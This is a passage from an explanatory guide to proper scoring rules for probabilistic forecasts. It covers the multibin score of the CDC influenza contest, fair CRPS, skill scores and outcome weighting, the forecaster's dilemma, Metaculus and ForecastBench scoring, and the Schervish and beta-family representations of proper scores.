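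The contest used a logarithmic score that gave credit for near misses. Under the rules in CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, the score is the logarithm of the total probability given to the correct bin and the bin on either side. If a team gives 20%, 30% and 10% to weeks 44, 45 and 46 and the season starts in week 45, its penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, instead of −ln 0.3, or 1.20, for week 45 alone. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* used the same one-bin margin for every target. The organizers later widened the margin to five bins on either side for the visit percentages.

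Johannes Bracher showed in a letter to *PNAS* that this *multibin* score is improper, and *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives the full argument. Adding up the probabilities of a bin and its neighbors is equivalent, apart from a constant, to applying the ordinary logarithmic score to a blurred forecast, in which each bin holds the average of itself and those neighbors. As with uniform mixing, the best report is the one that becomes the forecaster's belief after the evaluator's change, or comes as close to it as possible. Since blurring widens a forecast, the best report is narrower than the belief. It can look strange, as in Bracher's examples for the peak week with one week of credit on either side.

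| Belief about the peak | Best report | Expected penalty, honest | Expected penalty, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely | Week 4 for certain | 0.270 | 0 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 8%, 25%, 33%, 25%, 8% | Weeks 3 to 5: 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.447 | 0.375 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 17%, 17%, 33%, 17%, 17% | Half on week 3, half on week 5 | 0.637 | 0.462 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: 91%, week 5: 9% | 0.417 | 0.256 |

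In the third row, the forecaster gives no probability at all to the week they consider most likely.

Bracher then applied the trick to the national forecasts that a strong team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016/17. Each altered forecast used only the team's own probabilities, not the outcome. The altered versions scored better on all seven targets, with the mean penalty falling from 0.30 to 0.19 for the value one week ahead, from 0.39 to 0.33 for the starting week and from 0.62 to 0.59 for the height of the peak. Many of them had spikes of probability separated by gaps, which Bracher thought unlikely to be useful to health officials. The size of the improvement could differ for other teams or seasons, but its direction follows from the argument.

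Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose. The worry was that teams tune their models to the score that will judge them, and could drift towards such forecasts without noticing. At least one team had some protection against this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* explains that the team used the ordinary logarithmic score to weight models and for most internal evaluation, partly because that score is proper.

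Nicholas Reich and colleagues had already mentioned the impropriety in their own comparison of contest models. They defended the multibin score as a measure of "accuracy of practical significance". Missing by a tenth of a percentage point makes no difference to a hospital, and other participants had added that the score changes little when CDC later revises its data. The Reich group's reply to Bracher, *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, discussed how useful different scores are to health officials. Practical usefulness is a good reason to publish how much probability fell near the outcome, but it doesn't justify ranking teams by that number, because ranking creates the incentive to distort forecasts. Bracher proposed ranking by a proper score and reporting more readable measures beside it.

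From the 2019/20 season, CDC counted only the correct bin, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to Bracher's work and the reply. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes the single-bin rule and gives the formula for the contest's cap on the penalty, 10 per forecast. The cap is also improper, but this hardly matters. Under the single-bin rule, a forecaster gains by putting zero on a bin only if they believe its chance is below about 1 in 8,000, and with 131 bins the total gain is less than 0.01 per forecast. The older CDC rules created an odder incentive, because they assigned the penalty of 10 only when the probability was exactly zero. A team that had given the outcome 0.0001% would have received a penalty of 13.8, which is worse than if it had given zero.

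When the contest returned in 2021/22, forecasters predicted hospital admissions instead. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, a review by Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), evaluates those seasons with the *weighted interval score*. This score averages the interval scores of several prediction intervals and the absolute error of the median, and approximates the CRPS. It is proper, it never becomes infinite, and it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one, which is what the organizers had wanted from the multibin score. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports it relative to a baseline model (see "What does normalising or weighting a score do to it?"). *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) lists it with the CRPS among the common scores for epidemic forecasts.

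### Smoothing by the forecaster

When forecasters smooth their own probabilities before announcing them, the smoothing is part of the forecast, so it doesn't affect whether the score is proper. A proper score measures whether the smoothing helped.

Suppose a forecaster uses the share of wet days among ten independent past days as the forecast probability of rain. If the true chance of rain is strictly between 0% and 100%, there is some chance that all ten days were dry or all were wet, so the expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. Adding one imaginary wet day and one imaginary dry day turns ten dry days into a forecast of 1 in 12, or 8.3%, and makes the expected penalty finite. The effect on the Brier score depends on the true chance. If it is 30%, the added days cut the forecast's expected squared distance from it from 0.021 to 0.016. If it is 10%, they raise that distance from 0.009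 to 0.011, because they pull the forecast towards 50%.

The same method works for forecasts made from samples, such as the runs of a weather ensemble or the draws from a statistical model. Raw frequencies give a probability of zero to any outcome missing from the sample, and an outcome with a 1% chance is missing from 37% of samples of 100 draws. Adding a constant to every count removes the zeros and is equivalent to mixing the raw frequencies with a uniform forecast. For a given constant, the weight of the uniform forecast grows with the number of bins. With 50 draws and 131 bins, adding 1 to each count gives the uniform forecast a weight of 131/181, or 72%, while adding 1/131 to each gives it a weight of 2%.

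For numerical outcomes, *kernel density estimation* replaces each draw with a small bump and averages the bumps into a smooth density. The logarithmic score can depend heavily on the chosen width of the bumps. With bumps shaped like a normal distribution, halving the width adds about 23 to the penalty for an outcome that was four widths from the nearest draw.

*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) compares these conversions for Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty about their parameters with thousands of simulated parameter values. Each value implies its own distribution for the outcome. A forecaster can draw one outcome from each distribution and then use the raw sample, a kernel density estimate or a normal distribution with the sample's mean and standard deviation. The forecaster can instead average the distributions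 directly, which the paper calls the *mixture-of-parameters* method.

A yes/no event shows the advantage of averaging probabilities. Suppose three parameter values imply chances of rain of 1%, 2% and 6%. Averaging them gives a forecast of 3%. If we instead simulate one day from each value and use the fraction of rainy days as the forecast, all three days are dry 91% of the time, which gives a forecast of 0%.

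Krüger and colleagues call a conversion *consistent* for a score if its score divergence from the model's exact forecast goes to zero as the number of draws grows. Consistency requires only minimal assumptions for the CRPS, which can score the raw sample directly, while the logarithmic score needs a density and fairly strict conditions. The normal approximation is inconsistent whenever the model's forecast isn't normal. If the temperature will be near either 10 or 20 degrees, for example, the approximation peaks at 15 however many draws there are. The mixture-of-parameters method did particularly well in their simulations and an example with economic data, but it needs a formula for the distribution that each parameter value implies, which complicated models may not have.

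Consistency concerns only how faithfully the conversion reproduces the model. Krüger and colleagues note that if the model is wrong, an inconsistent conversion can by accident forecast better than a consistent one. They recommend improving the model in that case.

### Fair scores for small ensembles

Weather services can't run their models thousands of times, and an ensemble may have only five or ten members. The CRPS can score such an ensemble without smoothing, by giving each member equal probability. Its credit for spread is then half the average distance between members, taken over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Those self-pairs have distance zero, so they shrink the expected credit for an ensemble of m members to (m − 1)/m of its value for the distribution the members are drawn from.

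Even a perfect ensemble, whose m members are independent draws from the true distribution, therefore has an expected CRPS 1 + 1/m times that of the true distribution. The excess is 20% with five members and 2% with fifty, so a plain comparison favors the larger ensemble even if both come from equally good models. The missing credit also favors ensembles with too little spread. If the true distribution is normal and the members are independent draws from a normal distribution with the right mean, the spread with the best expected score is as follows.

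| Members | Best standard deviation, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 96% |

The correction is to leave out the self-pairs and divide the sum of distances by m(m − 1) instead of m². For any m, the expected score then equals the CRPS of the distribution the members come from, and is lowest when that is the true distribution. The statistician Christopher Ferro named scores with this property *fair*. A fair Brier score subtracts the term used in the section on observed frequencies to account for variation in a language model's answers, with ensemble members in place of answers. The fair CRPS subtracts this term at every threshold.

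The choice of version depends on whether one is judging the forecast or the model that produced it. If a user receives five runs and treats each as a 20% chance, that is a definite forecast, and the ordinary CRPS scores it properly. A developer who wants to know whether the underlying model is right, perhaps before running it more times, should use the fair version.

Forecasters can game the fair CRPS unless the ensemble members are independent draws. With two members, the score is zero whenever the observation falls between them, however far apart they are. A forecaster who chose both members could submit −1,000 and 1,000 degrees every day and always score zero. Two independent draws from a true normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 degrees score 1.69 on average.

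## What does normalising or weighting a score do to it?

A proper score stays proper when it is multiplied by a positive constant or when a term that depends only on the outcome is added. The forecasting platform Metaculus does both. For a yes/no question, its Baseline score takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, subtracts ln 0.5 and multiplies by 100/ln 2. Higher scores are better, with 0 for a 50% forecast and 100 for a certain, correct one. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects 28 points for forecasting 80%, 24 for 70% and 21 for 90%.

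The multiplier may also differ from question to question, as long as the judge fixes it before the outcome is known. Metaculus, for example, gives some tournament questions less weight because they are closely related to others. But if the multiplier depends on the outcome, the best report changes.

### Multipliers that depend on the outcome

Suppose a judge multiplies a proper score by w₁ if the event happens and by w₀ if it doesn't. The expected penalty is then

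q · w₁ · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · w₀ · S(p, 0).

Dividing this by q · w₁ + (1 − q) · w₀, which doesn't contain p, gives the ordinary expected score for an event whose probability is

q* = q · w₁ / (q · w₁ + (1 − q) · w₀).

Since S is proper, the best report is q*, not q. Likewise, for numerical outcomes, the best forecast has a density proportional to the weight times the true density. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) credits this result to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011).

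A common way to make this mistake is to divide each score by the score of a reference forecast on the same event. Suppose the reference always gives rain a 20% chance. Its Brier score is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry, so dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's penalty by 1.56 on wet days and by 25 on dry ones. If the true chance is also 20%, the best report is

0.2 × 1.5625 / (0.2 × 1.5625 + 0.8 × 25) = 1.5%.

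A forecaster who honestly reports 20% always gets a ratio of 1, because the reference is also 20%. Reporting 1.5% instead gives an expected ratio of 0.31, so a forecaster who knows nothing beyond the reference can appear to cut the penalty by 69%.

Dividing the Brier score by a number that doesn't depend on the outcome keeps it proper. For a yes/no event, the score of a 50% reference is such a number, because it is the same whether or not the event happens. The reference's *expected* score, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, also works.

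### Skill scores

Meteorologists divide by a reference for a good reason. Some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others, so raw scores from different sets of cases aren't comparable. A *skill score* is the improvement of the mean score over a reference forecast's, divided by the largest possible improvement. For the Brier score, where a perfect forecast scores 0, it equals

1 − (forecaster's mean score / reference's mean score).

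Here 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference and a negative value is worse. The reference is usually a long-run frequency.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite Allan Murphy's 1973 result that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. They reject a 2004 claim that this skill score is proper. The gain fades because the skill score divides one average by another, and a single outcome hardly changes the average of a long record. If the true chance and the reference are both 20% every day, and the forecaster must give the same report each day, the best reports are as follows.

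| Independent days in the record | Best report if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 12.8% |
| 100 | 19.4% |
| 1,000 | 19.9% |

The table also shows that averaging a hundred skill scores, each computed over ten days, leaves the distortion of a ten-day record even though the data cover a thousand days. It is safer to average the forecaster's scores and the reference's scores separately over the whole record, then divide once. The same applies to the ratios to a baseline model that CDC reports for its influenza contest.

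When forecasters are scored on the same record against the same reference, skill scores rank them in the same order as mean scores do, because the denominator is the same for everyone. The impropriety of skill scores matters when someone averages or compares them across records, or tunes forecasts to improve expected skill.

Another tradition builds the long-run frequencies into the score. An *equitable* score gives every constant forecast the same expected value, so always saying "dry" in a desert earns no credit. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) examines what such scores encourage. In the simplest case, the forecast is just "rain" or "dry". In a town where it rains on 20% of days, an equitable score gives a penalty of 0.8 for missed rain and 0.2 for a false alarm. Always saying "rain" and always saying "dry" then both have an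 average penalty of 0.16, and "rain" is the better forecast whenever its chance exceeds 20%. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, "rain" is better only when its chance exceeds 70%. A forecaster with a 50% chance of rain in both towns should therefore say "rain" in the drier town and "dry" in the wetter one.

SEEPS is an equitable score that many evaluations of AI weather models use for rainfall. Taggart and Loveday show that it can favor much wetter forecasts in dry climates and much drier ones in wet climates, even if the forecaster's beliefs are the same in both. Equitable scores of this family are proper but not strictly proper when applied to whole distributions. Taggart and Loveday also found that Jolliffe and Stephenson's argument that a proper score can never be equitable depends on assuming a smooth score.

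### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually ask how good the forecasts were after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted. After the financial crisis, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it.

Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes is outcome weighting with a weight of 1 for extreme cases and 0 for the rest. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution with everything below the threshold removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. For a yes/no event such as a flood, this means forecasting a flood with certainty every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, in which skilled forecasters look bad and always predicting calamity becomes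 a worthwhile strategy.

The simulation has 10,000 cases. Each outcome follows a normal distribution with a variance of 2/3, and the mean of that distribution varies across cases with a variance of 1/3. The first forecaster knows the mean in each case. The second always forecasts the overall distribution, which is standard normal. The third, an "extremist", knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it. The second column of scores uses only outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%.

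| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Gives the overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores better than the informed forecaster on the extreme cases and much worse on all the others. Lerch and colleagues found that this problem arises when outcomes are hard to predict. If the mean determined the outcome almost completely, the informed forecaster would score better on the extreme cases too.

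The last column shows the remedy. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

the ordinary CRPS with a weight on each threshold x. With w(x) = 1 above 1.64 and 0 below, it adds up the Brier scores for "at most x" over the high thresholds only. The weight belongs to the question and not to the answer, and someone can choose it before anything happens, so the score stays proper ("How is the family of proper scores organised?" covers such weights in general). Ordinary days count as well. On a day when the outcome is 0, the extremist pays for having given high values a large probability, which is exactly the penalty that the restricted score leaves out.

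If the weight is zero below the threshold, the score does not depend on how the forecast distributes probability there, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A weight that rises smoothly avoids this. With one such weight, the three forecasters score 0.053, 0.062 and 0.673. The logarithmic score has a counterpart, the *censored likelihood score* of Diks and colleagues, which treats all outcomes below the threshold as a single outcome.

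It is less clear whether weighting helps to tell two forecasts apart. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, using a standard test for a difference in mean scores. For the most extreme thresholds, the unweighted logarithmic score detected the better forecast more often than the weighted scores did. They explain this partly by a classical theorem that if one of the two forecasts is the truth, no test has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the difference in logarithmic scores. A weighted score therefore makes most sense when the user cares about high thresholds, and much less sense as a way to get more evidence from a short record.

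Weather researchers now use it widely. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI weather model with a conventional high-resolution one on heavy rain. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for forecasts that consist of a single number, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) supplies one. For a forecast of the median, this means raising the forecast and the observation to the threshold if they are below it, then taking the absolute error. With a threshold of 35 degrees, the score is 3 for a forecast of 33 on a day that reaches 38, and also for a forecast of 38 on a day that reaches 33. If both are below 35, the score is 0.

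### Weights hidden in the calendar

Forecasting platforms let people update their forecasts while a question is open and average the score over time. If the average covers only the days until the question resolves, each day's weight depends on the outcome.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the rule that Good Judgment Open and related platforms then used. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and otherwise resolves "no" after a year. If the answer is yes, the first two weeks are the whole record and have a weight of 1. If it is no, they are 2 weeks out of 52 and have a weight of 0.038. The best report for those two weeks is therefore

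0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.038) = 74%.

The size of the error depends on how early the question might resolve. If a question had a 1% chance of resolving "yes" after one day and otherwise ran for two years, the best report for the first day would be 88%.

The fix is to divide by the question's planned length instead of its actual length. Metaculus does this by scoring 0 for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Users who were right about an early "yes" often complain about their small scores, so the FAQ has an entry on this.

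Sempere and Lawsen thought that forecasts on Good Judgment Open started too high on at least one such question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, though they doubted that anyone had inflated them deliberately. Good Judgment told them that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during the US government tournament through which it became known, where other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule.

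### Subtracting a reference

Subtracting a reference forecast's score keeps a proper score proper, but dividing by it can make the score improper. In the rain example, the judge would subtract 0.64 on wet days and 0.04 on dry days, whatever the forecaster reported. The subtracted amount depends only on the outcome, so when the true chance of rain is 20%, the best report is still 20%.

Metaculus' Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and those of everyone else on the question, so the scores on each question add up to zero. An earlier version, the Relative score, compared forecasters with the median forecast, and many users found it demoralizing because the median is hard to beat.

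Subtraction keeps each report honest, but Sempere and Lawsen show that relative scores can still distort what forecasters do around the report.

- **Choosing questions.** Someone whose average Brier score is 0.16 will, on average, worsen it by answering any question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even if they know that chance exactly. Averages of relative scores have a similar problem.
- **Copying.** Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip questions, but it pays people to copy the crowd. Suppose two forecasters say 20% and 60%. A newcomer who says 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens, when the other two average 0.40, and 0.16 if it doesn't, when they average 0.20. The newcomer beats their average either way and has added nothing.
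- **Withholding information.** The reference is outside a forecaster's control only if they can't influence the others. Anyone who shares a good argument improves the scores that will be subtracted from their own. One leading Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less for this reason.

Prizes can again reward misreporting, because a prize is a function of the score and may not be proper itself. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with 30 other players, in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting the stated spread on two questions raised this to 17.3%. Metaculus instead divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total Peer score. It calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. As with skill scores, the reason is that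 one answer hardly affects the total.

### The ForecastBench index

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks language models and people for the probabilities of future events. Its entrants answer different questions, often years apart. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that it therefore replaced the plain Brier score with a difficulty-adjusted one:

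adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For questions taken from prediction markets, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For questions generated from databases, it estimates difficulty from the scores of all entrants. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) says that subtracting the difficulty doesn't affect whether a score is proper. This is right for the market questions, because an entrant's forecast can't change the difficulty. On the database questions, an entrant's own score feeds into the estimate, but with hundreds of entrants it has little effect.

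Propriety doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between entrants who answered different questions. That requires their advantage over the reference to be the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts. On questions where the market's Brier score was higher, the average entrant's was higher by only about two-thirds as much, so an entrant who gets hard questions looks better than it should. Dominus found that this made almost no difference to the comparison with the human "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the institute's own simulations, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score, 0.78 for a form of skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

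Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a further transformation, the *Brier Index*:

100 × (1 − √(mean score)).

The square root puts the result on a more readable scale, where always saying 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100, but it also makes the index improper. For a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the absolute error, for which the best report is 0% or 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, first called the index strictly proper and corrected this after readers objected. They point out that the distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, the best report is about 72%, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. Because the index takes the root after averaging, it ranks entrants on a given set of questions in the same order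 as the mean score. Taking the root of each question's score before averaging would have graded entrants by absolute error.

The transformation can change a forecaster's index over time even when their forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and their market score relative to the market price has stayed at −0.0173. But their published index for market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, because newer questions raised the average difficulty that the formula adds back. Their lead over the market price also shrank, from 3.99 points to 3.34. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score along with the index of an entrant who copies the price it was shown. In August 2026 that entrant's index was 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for the best AI system.

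### Numbers on different scales

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so if one country has 10,000 cases of a disease and another has 100, a 10% error in the first counts a hundred times as much as a 10% error in the second. An average over countries therefore mostly reflects the countries with the most cases.

Dividing each score by the observed number y is outcome weighting with a weight of 1/y, and it encourages forecasters to forecast too low. Suppose next week's count is equally likely to be 50 or 200 cases. The weights are 1/50 and 1/200, a ratio of four to one, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving 50 cases an 80% chance and 200 cases a 20% chance.

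Bosse and colleagues propose transforming both the forecast and the observation, for example by taking logarithms, and then applying the CRPS. Any forecast for a count implies exactly one forecast for its logarithm, so forecasters still cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. With logarithms, a forecast of 200 for an outcome of 100 gets the same penalty, ln 2, as a forecast of 2,000 for an outcome of 1,000. Zero has no logarithm, so the usual fix is to add a small number to every count first.

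The comparison with dividing by the outcome is instructive, because a change of variable turns the CRPS of the logarithms into

∫ (1/x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Computing the CRPS on the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome gives the threshold-weighted CRPS with a weight of 1/x. The score stays proper because the weight depends on the threshold x and not on the observed value y. Taking logarithms does change which errors matter, and it can give small places more influence than a health ministry would want. With the logarithmic score, transforming the outcome only adds a term that depends on y, so the differences between forecasters stay the same.

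David Bolin and Jonas Wallin proposed another solution in 2023, the *scaled CRPS*. With X and X′ as independent draws from the forecast, it is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The first term divides the distance from the observation by the forecast's own spread. On its own it would reward forecasters for claiming to be very uncertain, and the second term charges them for it, much as in the Dawid-Sebastiani score. To see that the result is proper, write D for the forecast's E|X − X′| and D₀ for the true distribution's. The average distance between a draw from the forecast and a draw from the truth is never less than (D + D₀)/2, because the score divergence of the CRPS is never negative. The expected score is therefore at least

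½ + D₀/(2D) + ½ ln D,

which is lowest at D = D₀, and the true distribution reaches that minimum.

Suppose two quantities are normally distributed, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 100. A different forecaster predicts each one, using a normal distribution with the right mean but double the true standard deviation. The mistake adds 0.09 to the first forecaster's expected CRPS and 9.2 to the second's, but it adds 0.14 to the expected scaled CRPS of both. The scaled CRPS can't be used for a forecast that consists of a single number, because such a forecast has zero spread.

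### Probabilities that don't add up to one

People and language models sometimes give probabilities that contradict each other, such as 70% for rain and 50% for no rain. Scoring "rain" and "no rain" as two separate yes/no forecasts under the Brier score gives a total of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it doesn't.

Predd and colleagues prove that for a continuous strictly proper score, every such *incoherent* set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that gets a better total whatever happens. No coherent set can be beaten in this way. Here, one such alternative is 60% and 40%, which scores 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't.

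The proof is easiest to picture for the Brier score. The two stated probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Coherent forecasts lie on the line between the two outcomes. Moving a forecast that is off the line to the nearest point on it brings it closer to both outcomes. The argument is similar for other scores, with the score divergence in place of squared distance.

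The usual repair for probabilities that don't sum to 1 is to divide each by their total, but the result doesn't always score better in every outcome. Dividing forecasts of 70% for rain and 50% for dry weather by 1.2 gives 58.3% and 41.7%. The Brier total improves from 0.740 to 0.681 if it stays dry, but worsens from 0.340 to 0.347 if it rains. Subtracting 10 percentage points from each gives the nearest coherent forecast, 60% and 40%, which scores better than the original in both cases. With more than two outcomes, subtracting the same amount from each can push a small probability below zero. The forecaster then sets it to zero and spreads the remaining correction over the others.

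The rival forecast also depends on the score. If the logarithmic score is applied to the two statements separately, the nearest coherent forecast, measured by that score's divergence, is 60.4% for rain and 39.6% for no rain. Dividing by the total fails under this score too, because if it rains the normalised forecast has a penalty of 1.078, compared with 1.050 for the original.

Dividing the reported probabilities by their total before scoring keeps a proper score proper, because it doesn't change a coherent report, and an honest forecaster's report is coherent. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sets negative entries to zero, divides by the sum and then applies the multi-outcome Brier score. The choice of correction still affects the results of an agent that often reports incoherent probabilities, so a benchmark should state which one it uses.

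The logarithmic score in its usual form, −ln pᵢ, needs some correction because it ignores the probabilities given to outcomes that did not occur. An agent that gave every outcome 100% would get a perfect score of 0 each time. The Brier score for several outcomes counts the probabilities of all outcomes, so it partly protects against such forecasts.

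## How is the family of proper scores organised?

Every concave curve between 0 and 1 gives a proper score for a yes/no event, so there are infinitely many proper scores. Hu and Kash (2025) observe in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* that people nearly always use one of a few, such as the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. Proper scores for yes/no events differ only in how much weight they give each probability at which someone might act. For other outcomes, statisticians usually sort scores by which part of the forecast affects the score.

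### One simple score for each threshold

Suppose carrying an umbrella means a loss of t and getting wet a loss of 1, with t between 0 and 1. Carrying the umbrella gives the smaller expected loss when the chance of rain is above t, so someone who follows the forecast p carries it if p is above t. Compared with someone who knows tomorrow's weather, this person has the following extra losses.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
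|---|---|---|
| Forecast above t, umbrella carried | 0 | t |
| Forecast at or below t, umbrella left at home | 1 − t | 0 |

The loss in the rain is 1 − t because someone who knew the weather in advance would still have paid t for the umbrella. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) calls this table of losses an *elementary score*, and meteorologists call t the *cost-loss ratio*.

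Each elementary score is proper. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)t from carrying the umbrella and q(1 − t) from leaving it. Carrying is better exactly when q is above t, so an honest forecast always leads to the better choice. But the score is not strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of t leads to the same choice. The elementary score for t = ½ is half the zero-one score.

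Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of elementary scores. (The conditions mainly concern jumps in the penalties and infinite values, and one can always add a term that depends only on the outcome.) Ehm and colleagues also credit a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, then

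S(p, 1) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, taken from p to 1,

S(p, 0) = ∫ t w(t) dt, taken from 0 to p.

The first integral covers the users whose thresholds are at or above the forecast, who are caught without an umbrella if it rains. The second covers those with lower thresholds, who carry one unnecessarily if it stays dry. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

For smooth penalties, the proof takes only a few lines. An honest forecast must be a minimum of the expected penalty, so the slope there is zero:

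q · S′(q, 1) + (1 − q) · S′(q, 0) = 0.

Dividing by q(1 − q) shows that S′(q, 0)/q and −S′(q, 1)/(1 − q) are equal, and we write w(q) for their common value. Integrating the two slopes gives the two formulas above. The slope of the expected penalty at any forecast p is (p − q) · w(p), so w can't be negative, or forecasters could lower their expected penalty by moving p away from q.

To find the weights of a given score, one divides the slope of its penalty for a dry day by p.

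- The Brier penalty p² has slope 2p, so its weight is 2 at every threshold.
- The logarithmic penalty −ln(1 − p) has slope 1/(1 − p), so its weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1.
- The spherical score's weight is 1/(t² + (1 − t)²)^(3/2), which is 2.83 at one half and falls to 1 at either end.

The weight also equals minus the second derivative of the entropy curve, so it is largest at thresholds where the curve bends most sharply. The lopsided curve q − q³ from the section on recognising proper scores has a weight of 6t, which is why its score penalised errors near 90% more than errors near 10%.

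A forecast p leads to the wrong decision only for users whose thresholds t lie between p and the true chance q, and each loses |t − q| on average. The score divergence is the weighted sum of these losses. With the Brier score's constant weight, it equals (p − q)².

Suppose one forecaster says 1% when the true chance is 0.1%, and another says 50.9% when it is 50%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points, so each error adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds 0.0067, about 42 times as much as the second, which adds 0.00016.

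### The beta family

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, arrange many of these scores along two dials, α and β, by using the weight

w(t) = t^(α−1) · (1 − t)^(β−1).

This formula is the beta density without its scaling constant. If α and β are equal, the score treats "yes" and "no" alike. Raising both while keeping them equal moves weight from the ends of the probability scale towards the middle.

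| α = β | Score | Weight at 1%, relative to 50% | Weight at 10%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −½ | Boosting loss | 127 | 4.6 |
| 0 | Logarithmic | 25 | 2.8 |
| ½ | A score between logarithmic and Brier | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 | Brier (halved) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A score between Brier and zero-one | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| very large | Approaches zero-one, after rescaling | 0 | 0 |

*Boosting* is a machine learning method that builds a classifier by combining many simple ones. Its usual loss function applies to a number that can take any value, not to a probability. Buja and colleagues converted that number into a probability and found that the loss becomes a proper score, with a penalty of √((1 − p)/p) if the event happens and √(p/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. This score depends even more on extreme forecasts than the logarithmic score does. They suspect that boosting works well despite this loss because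 the models it builds are very flexible.

Unequal values of α and β give asymmetric scores. If missing an event is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the sensible threshold for acting is 25%. The average threshold, weighted by w, is α/(α + β), so α = 1 and β = 3 put it at 25%. The penalty for forecasting p is then (1 − p)⁴/4 if the event happens and p²/2 − 2p³/3 + p⁴/4 if it doesn't. Forecasting 30% when the true chance is 20% adds 0.0027 to the expected penalty, about ten times as much as forecasting 80% when the true chance is 70%. Raising α and β in the same ratio concentrates the weight around 25%. The standard deviation of the thresholds falls from 19 percentage points at α = 1, β = 3 to 4 points at α = 25, β = 75.

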